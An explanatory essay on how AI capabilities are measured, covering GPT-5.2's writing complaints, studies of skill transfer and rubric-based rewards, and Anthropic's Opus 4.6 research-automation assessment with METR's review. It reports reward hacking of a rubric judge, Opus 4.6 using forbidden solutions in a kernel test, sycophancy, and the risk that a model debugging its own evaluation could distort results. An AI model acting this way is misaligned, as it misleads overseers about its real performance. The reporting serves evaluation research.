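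TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* (2025) reported that within a day of GPT-5.2's release, a Reddit user had complained in a popular comment that the model was too corporate and too safe. The blogger thezvi collected dozens of reactions in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. People who used the model for long programming jobs were often delighted with it, including one who found it borderline arrogant but didn't mind. Those who used it for conversation or brainstorming tended to find it cold, boring or argumentative.

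The data scientist Mehul Gupta also contradicted the claim about translation. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites his finding that GPT-5.2 translated worse than before, wrote in a flatter tone and had regressed in its instant mode. One review isn't conclusive, but OpenAI had given no translation score to compare it with.

### What Altman's admission establishes

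At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he answered, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had decided, for good reason, to put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that because it has limited bandwidth, it sometimes neglects one thing when it focuses on another. He hoped later GPT-5 versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

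Chief executives are rarely this direct about a current product, and Altman had no obvious reason to invent a fault in it. He also had access to internal tests and user data. But he cited no measurement, and he was answering a question based on user complaints. His admission is therefore good evidence that many users disliked the writing and that OpenAI's leadership agreed with them. It remains unknown how much worse the writing was and which kinds of writing were affected.

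The comparison was with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and promoted as natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the decline may have started with one of those. In *My GPT-5.2 Review*, the early tester Shumer (2025) thought that GPT-5.2 wrote somewhat better than GPT-5.1, apart from its heavy use of bullet points, but slightly worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He and Altman could both be right if most of the decline came with GPT-5.

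Altman's explanation is also about where the company put its attention. He didn't claim that training a model to reason makes its prose worse. More effort should fix the writing if OpenAI simply neglected it, but if the training itself makes answers denser and more list-like, improving them might reduce reasoning ability somewhat or require a different method. Altman's remarks don't rule out either possibility.

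Complaints about manner are also easy to confuse with complaints about prose. The policy researcher Miles Brundage ranked models by how well they avoid sycophancy, and thezvi reproduces the list. GPT-5.2 shares the top place with Claude Opus 4.5, and the April 2025 GPT-4o is in the bottom group. The ranking is rough and personal, and Brundage was still testing GPT-5.2 on very long conversations. But thezvi suspects that people disliked GPT-5.2's personality partly because it flattered them less. If so, some of the hostility may have been a reaction to OpenAI fixing the sycophancy seen in April, rather than to unwieldy sentences.

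### How people and models score prose

Evaluators mostly score writing with preference votes, model judges or rubrics. Each method can produce a number for a launch post, but also rewards some things a careful reader wouldn't.

Visitors to LMArena, a public website, compare two answers to the same prompt from unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by how often they win and against which models. Voters tend to favour long answers with headings and lists, so LMArena also publishes a ranking with "style control", which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting on the votes.

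For example, suppose a model wins 60% of its votes, so its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If the extra length of its answers alone multiplies those odds by 1.35, the odds for an answer of ordinary length are 1.5 ÷ 1.35, or about 1.11 to 1. The model would then win about 53% of votes, so length accounts for most of its lead.

This correction works for features that a program can count. Flattery is much harder to count, so a flattering model could keep most of its advantage. Style control is also an odd way to judge prose, because it adjusts for length and formatting, which are part of the prose's quality. If readers dislike GPT-5.2's bullet points, for example, the adjustment removes the effect of that dislike from the score.

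The LMArena votes do little to settle whether GPT-5.2 writes better or worse than GPT-5.1. AIgazine reports that in the style-controlled rankings from December 2025, the version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length came 17th and its GPT-5.1 counterpart came 8th. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 ranked higher, at 14th to GPT-5.1's 18th. The rankings also combine votes on all kinds of questions, so a vote for a correct answer to a physics question counts as much as a vote for a graceful paragraph.

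Model judges are cheaper than human voters but have their own biases. They often favour whichever answer they read first, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders. They also tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. Their scores may not match users' preferences at all. On EQ-Bench, where a model judge scores emotional intelligence, GPT-5.2 came third, well ahead of nearly every other model. The blogger thezvi noted this with some surprise in the same post that collected complaints about the model's personality. EQ-Bench may reward insight into feelings, and a model can show that insight and still be tiresome to talk to.

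In *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user had GPT-5.2 judge unlabelled answers and found that it repeatedly preferred GPT-5.1's. This is a little more interesting than an ordinary complaint, because any bias toward its own style should have led GPT-5.2 to prefer its own answers. However, the user picked the examples and wanted OpenAI to keep the older model.

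*Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking* describes another comparison, in which different models ranked three unlabelled summaries of the same lecture in the same order and gave nearly the same reasons. The user concluded that models converge on one notion of quality. Two judges ranking three texts at random would agree one time in six, so a single match is weak evidence. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the rankings are right, because models trained on similar text and feedback could all make the same mistakes.

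Rubrics are a poor way to grade prose, because a dull essay can meet every criterion on a sensible list. Putting each required point under its own bullet also makes an essay easier to grade, so rubrics may reward the habit that Shumer disliked.

Some test-makers test a skill related to good writing instead of judging the writing's quality. One task in NC-Bench's *openai/gpt-5.2* gives a model some passages of prose and a "story bible", the author's record of facts about the characters and setting. The model has to find every contradiction and report the paragraph and the exact words. A program can check the answers, and the skill is useful to an editor, but a novelist could have it and still write lifeless sentences. NC-Bench gives GPT-5.2 57.89% for creative writing overall and 100% for mathematics. Those scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that the model is 42 points worse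 at writing.

### Whether the scores match skilled readers

Skilled readers often disagree about writing, which puts a fairly low limit on how reliable any such score can be. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them almost as often. Those experts could consider facts and layout as well as prose, so agreement might well be lower if they judged style alone.

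The economist Tyler Cowen claimed that GPT-5.2 could write a Spanish poem as good as the median Pablo Neruda poem. Daniel Waldman, whom thezvi also quotes, doubted it. After looking at an attempt, he was impressed that the model could do it at all but placed the result below Neruda's median. One reader can also judge different aspects of writing differently. Shumer sometimes preferred the slower GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 for writing-heavy work because its message was clearer and better structured, although its prose could be rougher. Producing a single "writing" score would require deciding how much each aspect counts.

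Ordinary users and trained testers seem to have disagreed about the GPT-4o update, and the testers were closer to the truth. The testers had spent a long time with earlier models and knew OpenAI's rules for how ChatGPT should behave. They also judged the model's manner over whole conversations, while a thumbs-up usually records a reaction to one reply. But they couldn't name the fault, so a form with fixed criteria might not have captured what they noticed.

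Writing quality can be measured even when readers disagree about it. OpenAI could have shown professional editors unlabelled answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 to the same few hundred prompts and asked which they would rather publish. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. If editors had preferred GPT-4.5 in 60% of them, the result would have been four standard errors from an even split. At ten minutes each, the comparisons would take about 67 hours, far less than GDPval's grading. The result would have measured what users were complaining about, though it would still depend on which editors and prompts OpenAI chose.

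### Writing in the launches of 2026

Companies still praise their models' writing in general terms. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* covers the September 2026 launches of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic claimed that Opus 5.5's writing was easier to understand, and the new GPT-6 models were supposed to communicate more clearly. The article gives no score for either improvement, though it does give numbers for other claims. Anthropic said that attempts to get around boundaries fell by about 85% with Opus 5.5, and OpenAI said that Sol made about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor.

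The headline claims also favour fields with established tests. Anthropic opens *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July, with results in coding and knowledge work. OpenAI opens *GPT-6 Astra* by listing the fields in which it considers the model state of the art: computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, on coding, computer use and difficult exam questions.

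The new model could still be "easier to understand," and a customer can test that in an afternoon by running old prompts through it. Search Engine Journal recommends doing so whenever a default model changes, and keeping a fallback in case the writing gets worse. Altman said GPT-5.2 wrote less well than GPT-4.5, but without a published comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that loss its later models recovered.

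## Anthropic's claim that skill carries over from checkable to uncheckable tasks

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got better at mathematics and coding but worse at writing prose, so progress on checkable tasks doesn't automatically improve everything else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still expects most of that progress to carry over. He explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

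Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He was more confident about verifiable work, and expected AI to handle coding from start to finish in one or two years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

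Those examples are hard to verify for different reasons. Skilled readers disagree about novels, and a Mars mission takes years to succeed or fail. A laboratory can test a gene-editing method fairly quickly, but it takes judgement to decide, years earlier, that an odd feature of bacterial DNA is worth studying.

Patel objected that, by emphasising verification, Amodei seemed to doubt that the models generalise. He said people get good at both verifiable and unverifiable work. Amodei replied that generalisation was the reason he was almost sure, because "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". If he was wrong, he expected AI to do all the verifiable things and many of the others, but "we don't fully color in the other side of the box".

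Patel then doubted that AI limited to verifiable work could automate even software engineering, since Amodei's own work includes writing long memos about his vision. Amodei said such memos were part of running a company, though he agreed that engineers write design documents.

He gave no measurement or example of the generalisation in that exchange, though he had offered an analogy earlier in the interview. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of text, and its skill didn't carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He said reinforcement learning has likewise moved from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks, so he expects it to generalise too.

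The analogy supports broad training, but it gives weaker support to the claim that skill carries over from checkable to uncheckable tasks. The internet contains novels, essays and mission plans, so GPT-2's training data included examples of nearly everything people later asked it to write. Training on checkable tasks, even a broad collection of them, doesn't reward a model for writing a good novel.

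### What would count as evidence

Amodei's remark combines claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that some skill transfers. To test it, researchers could train a model only on checkable tasks, then ask people to compare its essays with the original model's without knowing which is which. New commercial models can't provide this evidence because their developers usually also train them on human preferences, which may explain any improvement in their essays.

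A stronger claim is that models improve at the same rate on uncheckable tasks as on checkable ones. Testing this requires a common scale, since ten points on a mathematics test and ten points in a preference vote aren't the same amount of progress. Researchers could compare how much a model improves at an open-ended task after training on checkable tasks with how much it improves after training on the open-ended task itself. They could also measure time horizons for both kinds of work.

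The speed of transfer only partly determines whether skill transfers far enough, since fast transfer might stall just short of a novel worth publishing and slow transfer might eventually produce one. Showing that skill transfers far enough would require finished work that meets an outside standard, such as a plan that mission engineers accept. Amodei said that some skill already transfers and bet that it would be enough. He never said that skill improves equally fast on both kinds of task, and his extra doubt about hard-to-verify tasks suggests he doesn't think it does.

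### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code. They lost 0.27 points on questions about law, medicine and finance, along with some fact-checking.

The 18 models differed in many ways besides the subject they were trained on, and eight of them got worse even in that subject. Hu and colleagues therefore also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics also improved coding, but training on either mathematics or code made the model worse at the legal, medical and financial questions. The copy trained on general knowledge problems got worse at those questions too, so poor transfer can't fully explain the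 decline.

Those questions also have answer keys, so the experiment tested whether skill carries over between subjects, but not whether it carries over to work that is hard to grade.

Other studies have found conflicting results even for transfer between checkable subjects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. Code training improved most other scores for a model already trained to follow instructions, but lowered most of them for the base model. Part of that drop occurred because the base model had picked up the rigid layout of code problems, so the grader couldn't find its answers to other questions. A model can therefore score badly on a transfer test without having lost any skill.

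*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models strong in mathematics and found similarly mixed results, with gains carrying over to other areas in some models but not in others. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compared training methods that don't use reinforcement learning and found that only training on long worked solutions consistently helped with other reasoning. The starting model and the training method seem to matter as much as the subject.

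Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to testing Amodei's claim because they also measured open-ended conversation. They started each run from the same small base model and used 5,000 prompts. One run used competition mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. Another used ordinary chat requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the replies. The table also includes General-Reasoner, an existing model whose developers used 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects.

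| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, checked answers (General-Reasoner) | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The conversation scores show how often a model judge preferred the model's reply to another model's. Mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, compared with 56.9 for chat training. The mathematics training included no conversations, but its gain was 45% as large as the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% as large on Arena-Hard.

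These results support the claim that some skill transfers, but they are evidence against the idea that performance on checkable and uncheckable tasks improves at the same rate. They also give reason to doubt that training on checkable tasks alone would go far enough, because General-Reasoner's much larger supply of checkable questions left it at almost the same level in conversation.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The base model had never learned to behave like an assistant, so mathematics training may have helped mainly by teaching it to answer the question. The reward model and the judge both approximate human preferences, so the chat-trained model practised on something close to the test. A different judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order, with 8.9 for mathematics training and 21.9 for chat training on AlpacaEval.

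Chat training also improved performance in mathematics about as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Most of that gain appeared after only 1,000 chat prompts. Training this short may mostly bring out abilities that the model already had, in which case the results are weak evidence about the far longer training of leading commercial models. Yin and colleagues also tested only single replies from small models, not much longer work such as a novel or a research programme.

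### Rewarding open-ended work directly

Developers depend less on transfer if they can reward open-ended work directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rubrics as Rewards* by using rubric scores as the reward. For each medical or scientific question, a strong model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually working from a good reference answer. A model judge then scored the trained model's answers against the criteria.

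Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. An answer gets 1.0 point for advising urgent care (an essential criterion), 0.7 for asking about other symptoms (important), 0.3 for explaining possible causes (optional), and 0.9 for avoiding a definite diagnosis. An answer that does everything except ask about other symptoms gets 2.2 of a possible 2.9 points, for a reward of 0.76. An ordinary verifiable reward is the same calculation with one criterion, "the answer is correct".

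The best results came from a looser version, in which the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating. On 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, a model trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. With a rubric based on a reference answer, the model scored 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% it scored with human-written rubrics.

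HealthBench suits this method because it also grades answers against rubrics. In their main evaluation, Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge as in training, GPT-4o-mini, so the model may only have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. They also report a relative gain of up to 7% over plain ratings on a multiple-choice science test, which is harder to explain that way.

A later study from the same company, Scale AI, shows that this risk is real. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models recheck its marks. When the trained model had only just started to get credit for a criterion, all three stronger judges rejected that credit 39% of the time early in the medical training and 65% of the time by the end. In about a third of all wrongly credited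 cases, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when the response met only one.

Using a stronger judge in training kept the rate between 15% and 21%, but didn't fix the rubric. In this study, judges preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts when they ignored the rubric, but preferred the trained model on 85.8% when they applied it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

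Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are lopsided. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including particular content, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but not every way it might become bloated or misleading. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the judges may share some mistakes because they were all AI models.

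*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same pattern over the course of training. The reward kept rising, while a separate quality score peaked and then fell, by 22 points on one set of research questions. The paper proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model isn't always trained on the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubrics before training starts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which combining rewards from checked answers and rubrics worked better than using either alone.

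Rubrics extend training to questions that experts already know how to answer. They help much less with a discovery like CRISPR, because someone would have to list the features of a good answer before anyone had found one.

### Large software tasks that are cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in April in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI had become far better at large software engineering (SWE) projects than at other work, provided the projects are easy to check and don't need new ideas. He estimated that AI's 50% time horizon on such projects was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had previously expected it to be about four times longer.

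METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so a factor of 20 would give 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt's own range was a month to several years. He thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

Greenblatt's evidence came partly from his own trials. After spending an hour or two on instructions, he set AI agents to work on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. He didn't say what the projects were, so nobody else can check those estimates. He also cites a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

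He thinks easy checks help both in training, when developers can use them as rewards, and during the work itself, when the AI can use them too. An agent can write a test suite, run it, fix what fails and repeat this for days, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

The second effect seems much larger to him. In his view, AI is far better at tasks it can check for itself than at tasks that only its developers can check during training. Its performance drops much less between that second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he's right, the impressive software results are poor evidence that training has improved checkable skills far more than uncheckable ones, because much of the lead comes from AI repeatedly correcting its work as it goes.

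However, Greenblatt found that AI had bad taste and judgement in many areas, and that these were improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. In one trial, agents had to improve already well-optimised AI research. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly by tweaking details, and were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

Greenblatt says taste doesn't currently carry over well from one domain to another. He suspects it comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the same domain. This is the most direct challenge to Amodei's optimism, but it rests on Greenblatt's experience rather than a measurement. It's also compatible with the modest claim that some skill transfers.

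One commenter on his post offered another explanation for the software results: these projects are easy to split into pieces that a large team could complete without understanding the whole, which may also be why AI does well on them. A long mathematical proof that depends on one new idea would help distinguish the explanations, because a program could check it with little computation but the work would be hard to divide.

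### Progress that a failing grade can hide

Greenblatt's impression that taste is improving slowly could partly come from how people judge it. Someone who asks each new model for a research idea and rejects all the ideas may see no progress even if they are getting better.

In August 2026 a researcher from MATS, an AI safety training programme, illustrated this with a single task. The researcher gave 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce an experiment from *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper that Amodei co-wrote.

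The experiment is a game about pictures of handwritten digits. A small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise a digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each uses a search program to plan its moves. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before most attempts began to pass. On a pass-or-fail measure, the ability seems to appear suddenly with GPT-5, because almost every earlier attempt failed and most attempts from then on succeeded.

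Newer models also failed in more advanced ways. GPT-3 soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 could define a program to recognise digits but made basic mistakes in the rest of the experiment, and GPT-4 Turbo filled the hard parts with placeholders. One of o1's three attempts had a genuine search and debate. Versions by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which makes the liar help its opponent. An attempt with only this error could meet 13 of the 14 requirements and still fail.

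The result also suggests that whether a task looks trainable depends partly on how good models already are at it. The early models would have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail check, because all their attempts failed. Grading against the 14 requirements can distinguish a bad attempt from a slightly better one, but only once models produce something worth grading. In 2023 the task might have looked impossible to verify because the attempts were so poor.

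This is a good reason not to treat repeated failure as proof that nothing is improving, but it isn't evidence that research taste is improving. The experiment involved one task and 36 attempts, and the original paper had been public for years, so newer models may have seen descriptions or copies of the code. Most of the work was also programming, which developers train models to do directly, so writing better code doesn't show that skill carries over to uncheckable tasks.

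The researcher could write the 14 requirements because the experiment already existed. There is no such list for choosing a research question, and the question's value may become clear only after years of work. A rising partial score also doesn't guarantee that a model will ever get the last part of a task right, especially if that part is judgement.

Experts could look for hidden progress in taste through blind comparisons of research proposals from older and newer models. They can say which proposal is better even if they would reject both. Someone would then have to carry out the ideas and wait for the results to learn whether the experts' preferences predicted good research.

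## Claude Opus 4.6: a staff survey in place of saturated tests

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge for itself whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace one of its junior researchers.

The decision mattered because of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. A model crosses the policy's AI R&D-4 (research and development) threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 adds that doing most of the researcher's short tasks isn't enough, because the job also requires competence over long projects.

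Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, explains that the company watches for this ability because automated research could give one country a sudden lead in military technology, or speed up AI development so much that many other risks increase.

Crossing the threshold would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had in place. It would also have required a written report making the case for what harm the model might do if it pursued goals of its own, and how Anthropic had reduced that risk. Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

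So the decision changed little about how Anthropic had to protect the model. It mattered more in the Risk Report, where the model's inability to automate research is the main argument that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is "very low".

### What a passed test can't rule out

Anthropic had built its automated tests to rule out the ability to replace a junior researcher. If a model can't do something every junior researcher has to do, it can't replace one. Anthropic learns much less from a pass, because the job also includes many things the tests don't cover.

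Some invented numbers show how such a test loses its value. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can replace a researcher, and that a model with this ability would pass the test 95% of the time. If models without the ability pass only 20% of the time, a failure lowers Anthropic's estimate from 10% to below 1%. A few generations later, models without the ability might pass 90% of the time. A pass would then raise the estimate only from 10% to about 10.5%.

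Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of research ability. The table shows the main results.

| Task | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a piece of low-level code (a "kernel") | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with an experimental harness |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
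| Build a harness that helps a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 at best, in two versions |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 at best |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests | 65.83% |
| Carry out scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.6124 |
| Fix the harder SWE-bench Verified issues | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 on average |

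Opus 4.6 missed three of these thresholds, but none of those failures could show that it was unable to do a new researcher's job. The forecasting threshold was an expert's result, and Anthropic estimated that passing the compiler's complex tests was equivalent to 40 hours of human work. A new researcher might miss both and still be good at the job. The SWE-bench tasks belonged to an earlier checkpoint in the policy, for software work that takes 2 to 8 hours. A score just under half on that benchmark is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in most of the hard tasks it examined.

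The set of scaled-down research projects was the test closest to a researcher's job. Anthropic regarded a score below 0.6 as strong evidence that a model couldn't replace a researcher, and a score above it as a reason to look more closely. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604. The designer of the tests had chosen the 0.6 threshold by judgement, so a difference of one hundredth is weak evidence either way.

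For the kernel task, Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came close to a 200-fold speed-up with the standard harness and went well past 300-fold with the experimental one. Anthropic took this to suggest that its tools might be limiting the model's performance. If so, a better harness could bring the model closer to the threshold without further training.

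For most of these tests, Anthropic reports the best of 30 attempts. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Reporting the best attempt is a cautious way to avoid missing a dangerous ability, but it means a test saturates long before the model becomes reliable. In two parts of a kernel test, Opus 4.6 repeatedly used solutions that the instructions forbade. Anthropic didn't think such problems changed its overall assessment of the model.

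Anthropic also concluded that its current cybersecurity benchmarks could no longer track progress. Opus 4.6 had solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when given 30 attempts at each.

In biology, Anthropic could still test how much the model helped people. In one trial, experts with doctorates used Opus 4.6 to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8, a limit it had lowered from 4.5 after consulting experts. The result was above both limits, but the change shows that even in a trial with human volunteers, the people running it have to decide what counts as dangerous.

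A trial like this works because nearly all the relevant failures appear in a document that specialists can grade after three days. Anthropic had no comparable trial for a year of research, so it surveyed its staff.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its harness and tools, was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic also included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because the heaviest users' work may be unusually easy to automate. But Anthropic acknowledges that people who use a model less may not know what it can do.

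At first, 11 of the 16 staff Anthropic asked said a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Nearly a third of the answers therefore suggested that the model was at or near the threshold.

Anthropic contacted those five. Some of their other answers had seemed inconsistent, for example when someone who thought the model could replace a researcher also doubted that it could handle week-long tasks even with help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary, the company reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement within three months.

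The comments explain why most of them doubted it. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and with some guidance it sometimes finished a week of junior-level work in under a day. But it lacked taste, missed consequences that the tests didn't cover, and had trouble changing its plans when it learned something new. It also couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself or judge which work mattered most to the company. Anthropic's automated tests barely measured these abilities.

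Respondents also estimated that they got 30% to 700% more done with the model, with a median of 100%. METR's trial gives a reason to distrust such estimates, since the developers who took part believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Anthropic also looked at how its staff used Claude Code, its coding agent, and this evidence may have been better than the survey. It found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. A model that regularly fails at routine parts of a job can't fully automate it, so such failures can help show that a model falls short of full automation, which the saturated tests no longer could. But the system card doesn't give the number of failures, describe the tasks or report how often the model succeeded at similar ones, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence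 is.

Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model", placed the model in a grey zone, and thought it highly probable that models could cross the threshold in the near future. It also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for this model, but recognised that a misaligned model could use such access to distort its own results.

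The Risk Report described the survey less carefully. It stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but omitted the five initial answers and the follow-up. Its executive summary described Opus 4.6 as "far from" able to automate research in important fields, while the main text made the weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

### METR's objections

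METR began an official review in March 2026 and published it on 8 May as *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

One of METR's more serious objections was that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw no chance had to give the same answer as someone who put the chance at 45%. If all 16 had thought Opus 4.6 had a one-in-five chance of being able to replace a junior colleague by May, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed it would. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

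A larger survey wouldn't have fixed this, because even if a thousand people had all ticked "under 50%", their answers would still allow any figure below 50%. That may be why METR treated the sample of 16 as only a minor weakness.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, especially how much a model they hadn't used for long would improve with better tools. The kernel result shows how large that effect can be, since one experimental harness more than doubled the model's best score. The survey asked staff to predict such effects for improvements that nobody had built yet.

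The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the decision. (ASL-4 is the level of precautions associated with the threshold.) The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who read that heading knew which answer the company expected. METR considered this a minor issue, and nobody has measured how much the wording affected the answers.

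Contacting only the five people with worrying answers could also have biased the result, because the follow-up could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. If any of the other 11 had misread the question and would have changed their answer to "likely" if asked, the follow-up would have missed them. People may also feel more pressure to reassure a colleague in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though Anthropic had given it only summaries of the conversations.

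Those summaries revealed an error in the Risk Report. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, although it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR treated the miscount as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. After the follow-up, 15 people had actually put the chance below 50%, and one hadn't directly answered.

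METR's broadest objection would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously before fully automating it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. The model would stay below the threshold because Anthropic would still need its researchers, but progress could become fast enough to cause the harm the threshold was meant to warn of.

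Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry already covered this possibility, since they apply to AI that can fully automate the work of top research teams "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" it. Anthropic judged that its models didn't meet that description either, but most of its evidence was about whether they could replace one junior employee. Its only direct evidence on speed was an early attempt to track the pace of model improvement. Anthropic said, with low confidence, that the pace looked relatively steady.

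### Why METR still agreed about the risk

METR relied on evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had its own tests of Opus 4.6, and by then the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and further analysis of how Anthropic staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the Risk Report's conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

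This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it's little help to a company deciding whether to release a model, because months of uneventful public use can only come after the release. METR's tests are also limited because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left its time horizon very uncertain.

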